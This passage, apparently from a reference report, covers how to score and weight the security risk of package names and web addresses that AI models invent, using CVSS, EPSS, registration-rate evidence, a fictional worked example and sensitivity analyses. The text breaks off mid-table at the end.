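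Khanmohammadi and colleagues used their score to test whether different instructions make models write safer code. They gave 1,126 requests from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models. The best score, 1.57, came from a model that also received the results of a security scan, and the worst, 2.28, came from a model with no security instructions. They conclude that scan results gave the most consistent improvement. But a lower average can also mean that a model wrote a larger number of minor flaws. Their significance tests found no clear difference in severity between the requests with scan results and those with no security instructions.

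False package names don't affect the risk score. Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted them separately and found that 285 of the 1,984 distinct Python modules and 21 of the 606 JavaScript packages in the original ChatGPT answers didn't exist. Most of the false names appeared only once, but a model that kept inventing the same name that someone could register could still have had a perfect risk score.

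*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* reports summed CVSS scores for scripts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The totals differ by less than 10%, and the paper concludes that the risk depends on the task rather than the model. The study's design made similar totals very likely. Each assistant wrote only three scripts, and the researchers told an AI reviewer to list at most five flaws per script. The reviewer found 45 flaws in nine scripts, so it must have reached the limit every time. Each assistant therefore had exactly 15 findings before duplicates were removed, and even a much less secure assistant could not have had more.

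### How far scorers disagree

Two people can give the same flaw different CVSS scores, and so can one person at different times. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently even for very common types of flaws. In a follow-up survey, 59 users rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings.

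That survey used an earlier version of CVSS. FIRST has since added guidance for ambiguous cases, which should help, but version 4.0 also has more metrics to disagree about. FIRST acknowledges its own experts disagreed about flaws that ended up close together in the ranking. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, says scores are subjective partly because of assessors' interpretations and biases. It adds that many organisations don't spend the time and money to fill in the optional metrics.

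Disagreement is likely to be worse for false names, since several metrics have no clear answer. At least two people should score a sample independently, and the evaluator should report how often they chose the same band. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to also publish the value of each metric. This is a good rule for evaluators because readers can see whether two scorers disagreed about the damage or only about whether an agent counts as a user.

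Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether security scores can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks of seven types, including prompt injections and attempts to extract a model. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC and two other systems. The researchers then averaged the models' answers and checked the reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the scoring factors are unsuitable for such attacks, especially those with a fixed set of values, as in CVSS.

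This agrees with the bunching of scores for malicious packages, but the method may have exaggerated that bunching, because averaging three models' answers removes some of the variation. The attacks may also be about equally severe, in which case similar scores would be correct.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan first checked the three models on nine known software flaws that people had already scored. The models' combined answers matched the human CVSS values exactly for seven flaws, but matched the SSVC values for only one. The researchers call the results closely aligned and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attacks becoming less common. Such changes could account for two of the eight SSVC mismatches. The others involve factors such as how much control the attacker gains, which shouldn't change over time.

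The models may have done better on CVSS because their training data included the scores. Public databases list CVSS values for well-known flaws, while SSVC values are harder to find. An evaluator who wants a language model to grade harm should therefore test it on newly found false names that people have scored privately, so it can't have memorised the scores.

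## Estimating how likely an attack is

The loss formula gives the harm an attacker could do with *k* names, but not the chance that anyone will try. That chance is low for most software flaws, and most known flaws never appear in anyone's attack data. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that about 12,000 flaws are exploited each month, roughly 4% of all published flaws.

A stricter definition of exploitation gives a much lower figure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) followed about 38,500 flaws published between March and December 2025. Seven months after publication, only 132 (0.3%) were on CISA's list, and 92 of those had been there by day 30. An evaluator who uses an attack rate therefore has to say what counted as an attack and over what period.

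### How EPSS predicts attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. It doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, publishes new scores every day. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) says the inputs include the flaw's age, the vendor, keywords in the description, CVSS metrics, online mentions and public attack code. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes EPSS as a machine-learning model with about 1,400 signals. FIRST has described the general method but does not share the data or the code.

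The current version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* measures how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. On the same May 2026 data, v5 scored 0.633 and v4 scored 0.514. EPSS is far better than guessing, but it still ranks many unexploited flaws above exploited ones.

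The 30-day period makes the scores look small. A flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation each month has about an 11% chance over a year. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) examined 113 flaws with a median EPSS score of 3% and found considerably higher values when it extended the period to 365 days.

Scores can also change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published in December 2025 that had an EPSS score of 3.5% after a week and 64% after 30 days. CISA added it to the list the following March. Anyone who quotes an EPSS score should therefore give its date.

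### Severity as a guide to attacks

In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci tested whether severity scores identify the flaws that attackers use. They used a case-control study, a method that researchers had used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer by comparing how many people smoked among lung cancer patients and among similar people without the disease. Allodi and Massacci treated exploitation in real attacks as the disease. Their possible risk factors were a high CVSS score, published attack code and attack tools for sale on black markets.

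They concluded that fixing a flaw only because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Published attack code was a much better guide, and fixing flaws with attacks for sale on black markets reduced the risk most.

Martinuz and Ceravolo's newer results are slightly more favorable to CVSS. They assumed a security team could examine only 5% of new flaws, and ranked the flaws separately by their CVSS and EPSS scores 30 days after publication. They counted how many of the flaws that CISA listed over the next 180 days were in the top 5% of each ranking.

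| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Later listed by CISA | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| CVSS range, depending on how ties are broken | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Expected from a random 5% | 2 | 0.6 |

CVSS did better than chance in both periods, but the numbers are small and ties had a large effect. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws tied at 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of the list. EPSS was clearly better than CVSS in 2025, but the 2026 group is too small to show which is better. Together, the two lists missed about half of the flaws that CISA later added. The EPSS results are for v4, and v5 may do better.

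The systems also disagree in other comparisons. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a study in which Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws. Only five flaws ranked in every system's top 100. A high *h*(*e*) is therefore weak evidence that anyone will attack, and an evaluator needs separate evidence of whether anyone will.

### How often outsiders register invented names

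EPSS doesn't cover false package names because they aren't published flaws. The best evidence about them comes from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, in which Churilov followed up on the 2,282 false names that five models produced in April 2026. By 7 November, outsiders had registered 25 of them (1.1%), or about 0.17% every 30 days if the pace was steady.

Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration isn't necessarily an attack. One of the 25 packages had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. The share of names registered for an attack is therefore between 0.04% (one name) and 1.0% (23 names). The lower figure is imprecise, because one case among 2,282 names has a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.01% to 0.25%.

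These percentages also include names that no outsider could have claimed, such as ones that PyPI blocks. The loss formula excludes those names by setting *r*(*e*) to zero, so an evaluator should multiply the loss by the attack rate among registrable names, which is higher. If half the names were registrable, the 1.1% would become 2.2%.

Churilov could also test whether publishing false names attracts registrations, because the list of universal names had become public by mistake on 30 April. Before checking the registries, Churilov made a written plan to compare the published names with 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, within groups of similar frequency and length. Grouping the names this way left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

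| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 | −2.0 (−6.9 to +2.5) |
| All false names | 1 of 104 | 24 of 2,178 | −0.1 (−1.1 to +4.2) |

The study found no sign that publication mattered, but it could have missed a fairly large effect. With groups this small, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to at least about 10.5%. The primary interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but a 2.5-point increase would still more than triple a rate of 1%.

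There are two further reasons for caution. Few attackers may have seen the list, since the archive that contained it had only 20 downloads and one known public copy remained. Churilov also didn't match the names on whether anyone could register them. PyPI would have refused most of the Python names on the earlier universal list. If it refuses universal names more often than the others, the published group would have few registrations even if many attackers read the list.

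The experiment can't show that hallucination caused any of the 25 registrations, because it has no comparison group of similar names that models don't invent. Some people publishing new packages will happen to choose the same sensible name as a model. Outsiders registered 1.0% of the universal names, which every model gives, and 1.1% of the others. We might expect attackers working from models' answers to prefer the universal names, so the similar rates are evidence that attackers weren't working this way. The evidence is weak, because blocked names could hide a preference.

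### Names that once carried malware

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with its own placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone.

Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. This seems too strong for the 13 on npm, because npm holds those names and an outsider can't register them. The ten on PyPI are a danger only if PyPI would let someone use them again, and Churilov doesn't report whether it would. An evaluator should assign registrability labels to these names in the same way as to any others.

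The malware predates the models' giving the names in April 2026, so those answers can't have prompted the attacks. An earlier model might have given the same names, or the 2026 models might have learned them from text that mentioned the malicious packages. The attackers and the models might also have arrived at the same plausible names independently.

Attackers can find plausible names without a model. Sonatype's *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks* analyses 4,309 malicious packages and finds that attackers rarely relied on obvious misspellings alone. They mostly used names that would look normal in a programmer's work, such as those of plugins, configuration tools and wrappers. A model is likely to invent the same kinds of names.

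### Unit 42's malicious addresses and early warnings

Unit 42 offers two kinds of evidence that attackers exploit web addresses invented by models. The first is a set of 13,229 addresses that its systems flagged as malicious, about two-thirds for malware and a sixth for phishing. This shows that models sometimes give people dangerous addresses, but not that an attacker registered any of them because a model had invented it.

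The share of malicious addresses stayed near 0.6% at every temperature, even though dead addresses were more common at the highest setting. We would expect roughly this pattern if many of the malicious addresses came from training data and most of the dead ones were invented, but Unit 42 didn't test this explanation.

The stronger evidence is that Unit 42 recorded some invented domains before anyone registered them. It says they were registered 18 to 51 days later, although the shortest gap among the cases it describes is 23 days.

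| Target of the fake site | Time between Unit 42's prediction and registration |
|---|---|
| Customers of a postal delivery service | 51 days |
| Customers of a sports betting company | 45 days |
| Customers of a competing betting company | 40 days |
| Customers of a European bank | 35 days, for a domain that someone had registered before |
| Customers of a postal service's online marketplace | 23 days |
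| Staff at a bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before the prediction |

These predictions are useful to defenders whatever the cause. Unit 42 was watching for the marketplace domain and detected its registration the same day. But its examples can't establish how accurate the method is or give an attack rate. For that, Unit 42 would have to report how many domains on its watch list were never registered and how many were registered by outsiders for harmless reasons.

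They also don't show how the attackers chose the names. In the marketplace case, the attacker left files showing that an AI coding assistant helped build the fake site. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker used a model's prediction to choose the domain, but the logs it describes don't show the assistant suggesting it. They cover copying the shop, writing the server code and collecting stolen details.

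The bank in the Emirates is the best example of the alternative. The attacker registered that domain in April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Unit 42 says that people and models can produce the same name independently. Several of the domains add a word such as "login", "business" or "app" to a brand name, which criminals were doing long before chatbots existed.

A better test would compare the domains that models invented with a list made without a model, for example by combining the same brands with common words. If attackers registered the models' domains more often than equally plausible ones from the other list, that would be evidence that they were using models to choose domains.

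If a model sends someone to a malicious domain, the harm is the same whether the attacker got the name from a model or thought of it unaided. The source of the name matters when an evaluator wants to predict how attackers will respond. If attackers consult models, the names a model repeats most should attract the most registrations, and changing the model should change which names they register. If they choose names on their own, fixing the model will reduce visits to the malicious sites but won't stop attackers from creating them.

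### The npm campaign of August 2026

In August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788. The headline attributes the package names to hallucination, but the article says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", and it reports no test of whether any model produces them.

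The Hacker News (2026) repeated the cautious wording, but the French site Clubic stated outright in its headline that the packages exploit AI hallucinations (Loupia, 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*).

Later analyses point to a different explanation. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) doesn't mention hallucination and describes names that the attacker seems to have generated automatically by combining a few recurring terms. CloudSEK (2026) traced 993 packages and found that their names copy the private package names of T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff.

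This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. Many companies keep private packages on their own servers. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, a badly configured build system may download the public one instead. The attacker needs to know the names of the company's private packages, but doesn't need a chatbot to suggest them to anyone.

CloudSEK's evidence is strong. Prefixes alone link 850 of the 993 names to T-Bank, and some names contain internal service names too specific to guess. The malware also checks whether it can reach the bank's internal systems before contacting the attacker's servers. OSV's *MAL-2026-12261* (2026), a public malware record for one of the packages, includes a separate Amazon Inspector analysis that also describes the name as a probable dependency-confusion lure.

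The link to hallucination was therefore an assumption, and the evidence now favours dependency confusion. A model could have helped the attacker write some of the names, but nobody has shown that it did. An evaluator who counted all 788 packages as slopsquatting would have badly overstated the attack rate. Before counting a malicious package, the evaluator should check that a model gave its name in answer to an ordinary question, preferably using a record that predates the package. CloudSEK also found no evidence that the campaign had compromised anyone, so even a correctly classified package is evidence only of an attempted attack.

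### Should today's attack rate be a weight?

Security researchers have long argued whether to rank flaws by what attackers could do or by what they are likely to do. No one seems to have published a similar debate about false names, but the same arguments apply.

The attack rate is worth using because effort is limited. Cisco Talos argues that a flaw with a severity of 9.8 that nobody exploits is a very different problem from one with a severity of 7.2 that attackers are using now. Empirical Security says that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more can mean acting on over half of all published flaws, few of which attackers will ever use. The gap between possible and actual attacks is even wider for false names. If an evaluator reports the loss from an attack on every registrable name, and attackers have registered fewer than 1 in 100, readers may spend money on a danger that is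 still very rare.

However, a low attack rate today may not last, because attackers respond to opportunities. The spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment missed every spam message once the spammer adapted. After npm removed nine of the npm campaign's first ten packages, the attacker was publishing again within about a day, according to CloudSEK, and later waves changed whatever had made the earlier ones easy to detect.

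Past attacks are also a poor guide to new ones. *FORGE* (2026) cites work showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when serious flaws enter CISA's list. EPSS is at least trained on thousands of exploited flaws, while the evidence for invented package names includes one confirmed case.

The 1-in-100 average is a reasonable estimate of present losses across many ordinary names, but an evaluator shouldn't apply it to the most dangerous ones. Most of Churilov's 2,282 names came up only once or twice, so few attackers would have wanted them. A name that a popular assistant gives thousands of people a day would be a much better target, and its chance of attack is probably well above the average.

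### Reporting both figures

An evaluator can avoid choosing by publishing two numbers with different labels. The "loss if attacked" is *L*(*k*), for a stated budget. The "expected loss at the current attack rate" needs one more quantity, *w*(*e*), the chance that an attacker registers the name within a stated period. It is

Σ *w*(*e*) *p*(*e*) *r*(*e*) *a*(*e*) *h*(*e*), summed over all false names *e*.

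This sum covers every false name, not just the *k* most valuable, because the attack rate already accounts for how few names attackers register. Like the loss formula, the sum was constructed for this reference.

The two numbers can rank models in opposite orders. Model A, from the earlier example, gives false names in 5% of queries, spread evenly over 50,000 names. Model B gives one particular false name in 1% of queries. The table assumes that all names are registrable and uses the lowest and highest rates of malicious registration consistent with Churilov's 25 cases.

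| Exposed queries per million | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| If attacked, one name registered | 1 | 10,000 |
| If attacked, 100 names registered | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected at a rate of 0.04% | 22 | 4 |
| Expected at a rate of 1.0% | 500 | 100 |

At the current attack rate, Model A looks five times worse than Model B, because applying the same rate to every name gives the same comparison as the ordinary error rate. But Model B's expected figure averages two very different outcomes. At an attack rate of 1.0%, there is a 99% chance that none of its queries are exposed and a 1% chance that 10,000 per million are. A company that could not survive the second outcome should give more weight to the loss if attacked.

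The expected figures are for the end of the six months. Losses over the whole period would be lower, because attackers register names at different times and registries remove some of the packages. The evaluator should publish the period, the date of the check and the definition of an attack next to the rate, and update all of them when new evidence appears.

Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the exact rate. Suppose it costs a developer $500 to stop a model from giving a certain name. If an attack through that name would cause losses of $10 million, the fix is worth its cost when the chance of attack is above 0.005%, so it is worthwhile even at the lowest rate, 0.04%. If the loss would be $100,000, the threshold is 0.5%. That lies between the lowest rate and the highest, 1.0%, so the developer would want to know what was in the 22 packages that Churilov didn't inspect.

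## Combining the parts into a score

Adding a single factor to an error count can change which model looks worse. In its study of web addresses, Unit 42 gave the same prompts to two models, which it calls LLM1 and LLM2. Its figures allow the models to be compared by how many addresses were dead and by how many an outsider could claim.

### A real ranking that reverses

Among LLM1's distinct addresses, 44.6% did not resolve, compared with 27.5% of LLM2's. But most dead addresses are useless to an attacker, who can normally register only an invented root domain. Invented root domains accounted for 20.0% of LLM2's dead addresses. Unit 42 gives LLM1's share only in a chart, but readers can calculate it from the totals in the text.

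1. LLM1 produced about 1.2 million distinct addresses, and 44.6% of that is 535,200 dead ones.
2. The two models had 809,455 dead addresses between them, which leaves 274,255 for LLM2.
3. Invented root domains account for 20.0% of LLM2's dead addresses, or 54,851.
4. Both models together had about 87,630 addresses of this kind, which leaves 32,779 for LLM1. That is 6.1% of its dead addresses.

| | LLM1 | LLM2 |
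|---|---|---|
| Dead addresses, as a share of all addresses | 44.6% | 27.5% |
| Unregistered root domains, as a share of dead addresses | 6.1% (derived) | 20.0% |
| Unregistered root domains, as a share of all addresses | 2.7% (derived) | 5.5% (derived) |

The ranking reverses, and LLM2 now looks twice as bad as LLM1. Rounding can't explain the reversal. The 1.2 million could be rounded from anything between 1.15 and 1.25 million, which would put LLM1's final figure between 2.5% and 3.0%. A separate calculation from the shares of false paths gives 2.9%.

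The derived figures do rely on Unit 42's breakdown by false part, which conflicts with its count of 250,000 unregistered domains.

Even if the breakdown is right, LLM2 may not be the more dangerous model. The figures count distinct addresses, not how often a model gave each one, and several addresses can share a root domain. LLM2 had 1.67 times as many addresses with an invented root, but if it also had 1.67 times as many addresses per invented domain, an attacker would get the same number of domains from either model. That is quite possible, since the three addresses that Unit 42 lists for one invented domain all came from LLM2. The comparison also leaves out answers that contained no address, so declining to give one doesn't count in a model's favor. Nor does it measure whether anyone would open the links or what would happen if they did.

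### A full example with invented numbers

No published study seems to have measured all four factors of the loss formula for the same set of names, so **all the numbers in this example are fictional**. Model X and Model Y each give six false package names. The probability *p*(*e*) is given in mentions per million queries. The harm *h*(*e*) is $1,000 if people mostly install the package on their own machines, and $10,000 if they mostly install it on build servers that hold company passwords. The harm is in dollars because severity scores such as AIVSS can't sensibly be added or averaged.

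| False name | *p*(*e*), per million queries | *r*(*e*) | *a*(*e*) | *h*(*e*) | Loss if attacked, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 400 | 0 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $0 |
| X2 | 250 | 1 | 0.4 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| X3 | 300 | 1 | 0.3 | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| X4 | 160 | 1 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| X5 | 120 | 1 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| X6 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Y1 | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $250,000 |
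| Y2 | 150 | 0 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Y3 | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Y4 | 50 | 1 | 0.4 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Y5 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Y6 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The example's frequencies are plausible, although a real model invents far more than six names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the false Python names that all five models produced averaged about 280 mentions per million Python answers. The example is less realistic about registration, because outsiders could register fewer than half of the names on that study's earlier list.

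The last column is the product of the other four, so for X2 it is 250 × 1 × 0.4 × $1,000 = $100,000. *L*(*k*) is the sum of a model's *k* largest losses.

| Per million queries | Model X | Model Y | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False names given (plain error rate) | 1,240 | 810 | X |
| Loss with *k* = 1 | $100,000 | $250,000 | Y |
| Loss with *k* = 3 | $270,000 | $310,000 | Y |
| Loss with unlimited *k* | $380,000 | $325,000 | X |

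Model X makes about 50% more errors than Model Y, but an attacker with one registration can do two and a half times as much harm through Y. Most of Y's loss comes from a single name, while X's is spread over several of similar value, so X becomes worse once the attacker can register all of them. Spira and colleagues found both patterns in real models. For the same repository, some models gave one false address in over 90% of runs, while others gave several different ones.

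The most frequent name isn't always the most valuable to an attacker. X1 is Model X's most common mistake, but no outsider can register it. X3 comes up more often than X2, but fewer people act on it.

The zero for Y2 may be the most important entry in the table. If the registry stopped blocking that name, an attacker could use it to cause a $750,000 loss, and Model Y would be worse at every budget. An evaluator should therefore check the *r*(*e*) label of a name like this by hand, even though the name adds nothing to the current score.

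Y2 also shows why the factors have to be multiplied. If an evaluator instead rated each factor from 0 to 10 and averaged the four ratings, Y2 would come near the top of the list, because its high ratings for frequency, use and harm would make up for the fact that nobody can register it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes such as country rankings, calls this compensation and warns that a sum lets a surplus in one dimension offset a deficit in another.

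Adding the losses from different names is also compensation, since five names with small losses can count as much as one with a large loss. This is reasonable here because the losses are all in dollars and the evaluator wants their total. It is less reasonable for a company that could absorb five small losses but not a single large one.

### One number, a table or a threshold

The evaluator now has to decide what to publish. The three main options suit different readers.

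A leaderboard needs one number per model so that readers can sort the models. The natural choice is *L*(*k*) for a budget *k* that the evaluator fixes before seeing the results. In the example, anyone who chose *k* afterwards could make either model win. According to the OECD, a single figure is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators and attracts attention to the subject, but it can also hide a serious failing and make it harder to see what needs fixing.

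A score with only rough weights can still rank models, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores medical advice from language models by looking for risky phrases, such as instructions to change a dose, and giving each phrase a weight that the researchers set by hand. They describe the weights as relative severity, not calibrated estimates of harm, and intend the score for comparing models rather than as a threshold for deployment.

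A table of components takes longer to read but helps a developer decide what to do.

| Component, per million queries | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| False names given | 1,240 | 810 |
| False names given that an outsider could register | 840 | 660 |
| Installations if an attacker held all of those names | 335 | 325 |
| Share of the total loss from the most valuable name | 26% | 77% |

The difference in error rate mostly disappears by the third row, because the two models lead to almost the same number of malicious installations. The last row shows that Model Y is much easier to fix. Blocking Y1 would cut its total loss from $325,000 to $75,000, while blocking X2 would cut Model X's only from $380,000 to $280,000. A leaderboard for *k* = 1 would rank Y last and would not show that one repair would put it well ahead of X.

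The full table of names is even better for a bug queue, the list of problems a developer works through. The developer can sort the table by loss and see which factor to reduce for each name. X6 is rare but ends up on build servers, so restricting what those servers install may help more than changing the model.

Under a threshold rule, a model fails if any single error is bad enough, whatever its average. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this rule can make. The researchers had three models translate passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, and specialists marked the errors. A minor error counted for 1 penalty point, a major error for 5 and a critical error for 25. They divided the total by the length of the passage and subtracted the result from 100. A score of 87 was a pass.

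Zainaldin and colleagues scored 30 translations from a Greek book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English before. 63.3% of the translations passed, but only 43.3% did when any critical error meant failure. The difference was six translations that had scored well enough to pass despite containing a critical error. Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the stricter rule for readers who can't check a translation against the Greek. They think the plain score may be better for experts, who can spot an isolated mistake and correct it.

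Someone who installs a package on an assistant's advice is usually more like the reader who can't check. A threshold is therefore a good basis for a release decision, and it gives the developer a definite condition to meet. Suppose a company refuses to release a model if any one name could cause a loss of more than $200,000 per million queries. Model X passes without changes, and Model Y passes once the developer blocks Y1.

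But this rule doesn't count losses below the limit. A model with fifty names worth $190,000 each would also pass, although an attacker with a large budget could cause a loss of $9.5 million. The company should add a second limit, on *L*(*k*) for the largest budget it considers realistic.

A threshold for "any error" also depends on how many queries the evaluator runs. A name that appears in 10 of every million queries has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 10,000 queries and a 63% chance in a test of 100,000. The rule should therefore specify the number of queries, or a model could pass because its test was short.

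### Changing the harm weights

The harm figures are the weakest inputs in the example, as they would be in most real evaluations. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produced them. It adds that equal weights are still weights, so counting every error equally is also a value judgement.

Multiplying every harm figure by ten would make all the losses ten times larger and leave the ranking unchanged. Only the ratio between the harm figures affects the ranking, so the test should keep one fixed and vary the other. The next table keeps the harm on a person's own machine at $1,000 and raises the harm on a build server from $3,000 to $30,000. Losses are in thousands of dollars per million queries.

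| Harm on a build server | *k* = 1, X and Y | *k* = 3, X and Y | Unlimited *k*, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 100 and 250 | 270 and 310 | 345 and 325 |
| $10,000 | 100 and 250 | 270 and 310 | 380 and 325 |
| $30,000 | 150 and 250 | 340 and 310 | 480 and 325 |

Model Y is worse at *k* = 1 and Model X is worse with an unlimited budget, whichever weight the evaluator uses, so the evaluator can publish both rankings. At *k* = 3 the order depends on the weight, so the evaluator can only report a range of $270,000 to $340,000 for Model X, against $310,000 for Model Y, without ranking them. The evaluator can also publish the break-even point of $24,000. If a compromised build server costs more than that, Model X is worse at this budget.

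Model Y's losses don't change, because Y2, the only one of its names that reaches build servers, is blocked. If an evaluator had labelled Y2 wrongly, the table would be very different.

Inputs other than harm can also reverse the order. If a quarter of the people who received Y1 installed it, instead of half, Model Y's loss at *k* = 3 would fall to $185,000, well below Model X's. The OECD recommends varying every doubtful choice, including the data, the weights and the method of combining them, and publishing each rank with its range. With many names, the easiest way to do this is to have a computer draw each uncertain factor at random from its plausible range and recalculate the scores, repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often each model scores worse.

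Translation researchers have been weighting errors for years. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each weight, they resampled the data and checked whether the ranking of the translation systems stayed the same. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. The researchers left out the "critical" grade because they expected raters to disagree about where it began.

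An exploitability score needs weights that reflect damage. The weights that give the most stable ranking may not do that, so an evaluator who chooses weights for stability could get a ranking that is consistent but measures the wrong thing.

Sometimes no set of weights helps much. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) ran a similar test with four sets of weights. With weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, the average rank correlation was 0.27, where 1 means an identical order. The other three sets all scored about 0.05. The researchers chose the first set because it was the most stable, but 0.27 is too low to trust the ranking with any of these weights.

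*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) offers a better model for publishing such a check. It compares five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters. One version of its score counts only major errors, and others weight them at three, five and ten times a minor error, so readers can see which comparisons hold in every version. Ding also cites an earlier study in which the interpreter made 49 errors and the machine 28. The gap was much smaller for major errors, at 1.9 and 1.4 per 1,000 words.

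### One rare and expensive error

A heavy weight also magnifies the effect on the score of uncertainty about how often an error occurs. In Zainaldin and colleagues' study, Gemini had a higher average score than Claude on Galen's *On Mixtures*, 97.1 against 96.2. But Claude did better under the rule that any critical error means failure, because all ten of its translations passed and one of Gemini's failed due to a single critical error. With ten passages each, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 2% to 40% for Gemini and 0% to 28% for Claude, so the reversal could easily be chance.

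Wang's severity slopes have the same weakness even with 10,000 questions per model, because a large benchmark can still contain very few of the most serious errors. The AI judges graded 5,548 of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors above the cutoff, and the 95% interval for its slope was 0.58 to 0.61. Mistral-Small-24B had only 41 errors above its higher cutoff, and its interval was 1.06 to 1.45.

In the invented example, the problem is X6. If the evaluator estimated all the frequencies from 100,000 queries, Y1 would have appeared 50 times, but X6 only once. A single appearance is consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 57 per million. At the top of that range, X6 alone would cause a loss of $283,000, more than Y1 would, and Model X would be worse at every budget. So a name that accounts for fewer than 1% of Model X's errors could determine which model is worse.

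More queries would narrow the range. The next table assumes that X6's true rate is 10 per million queries and that the other inputs are exact.

| Queries | Expected appearances of X6 | 95% interval for the loss from X6 | Model X's loss at *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | $9,000 to $283,000 | $270,000 to $473,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | $27,000 to $92,000 | $270,000 to $282,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | $41,000 to $61,000 | $270,000 |

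Model Y's loss at *k* = 3 is $310,000, so a million queries would be enough to show that X6 doesn't reverse the order at the original harm weights. The lower end of the range stays at $270,000 because X2, X3 and X4 cause that much loss without X6.

As a rule of thumb, the relative margin of error is 2 divided by the square root of the number of appearances. Estimating the rate to within 50% therefore takes about 16 appearances, and estimating it to within 20% takes about 100. At the average price per answer in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a million queries would cost about $5,800 and ten million about $58,000.

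These should be new queries, because the test in which a rare name was first found tends to overstate its rate. If X6 did not appear in a million new queries, the rule of three would put its rate below 3 per million and its loss below $15,000.

Most of those queries would be wasted, though, because X6 probably comes up only when people ask about one subject. Suppose it appears in 20% of answers to a question that makes up 1 in 20,000 queries. For a few dollars, the evaluator could run that question 400 times and measure the 20% to within about four percentage points. The evaluator would still need usage data to know how many people ask it.

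More queries also don't improve the estimate of harm. After a million queries, the upper limit for X6's frequency is about 3.4 times the lower one, while the harm figures in the sensitivity check differ by a factor of ten. At that point, the evaluator would learn more by asking a few companies what a compromised build server had cost them.

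## Gaming, changing registries and the publication of results

Once an evaluator publishes a score, developers will try to improve it, and some ways of doing so don't make users any safer. Registries also keep changing after the test, so an unchanged model can later get a different score.

### Refusals and denominators

The easiest way for a model to avoid naming a false package is to not answer. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst when false packages are counted per package mentioned but best when they are counted per response. Churilov attributes the difference mainly to refusals. The model's lowest reasoning setting, used to save money, may also have contributed.

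The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Questions refused | False share of packages mentioned | Responses with a false name, all questions | Responses with a false name, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
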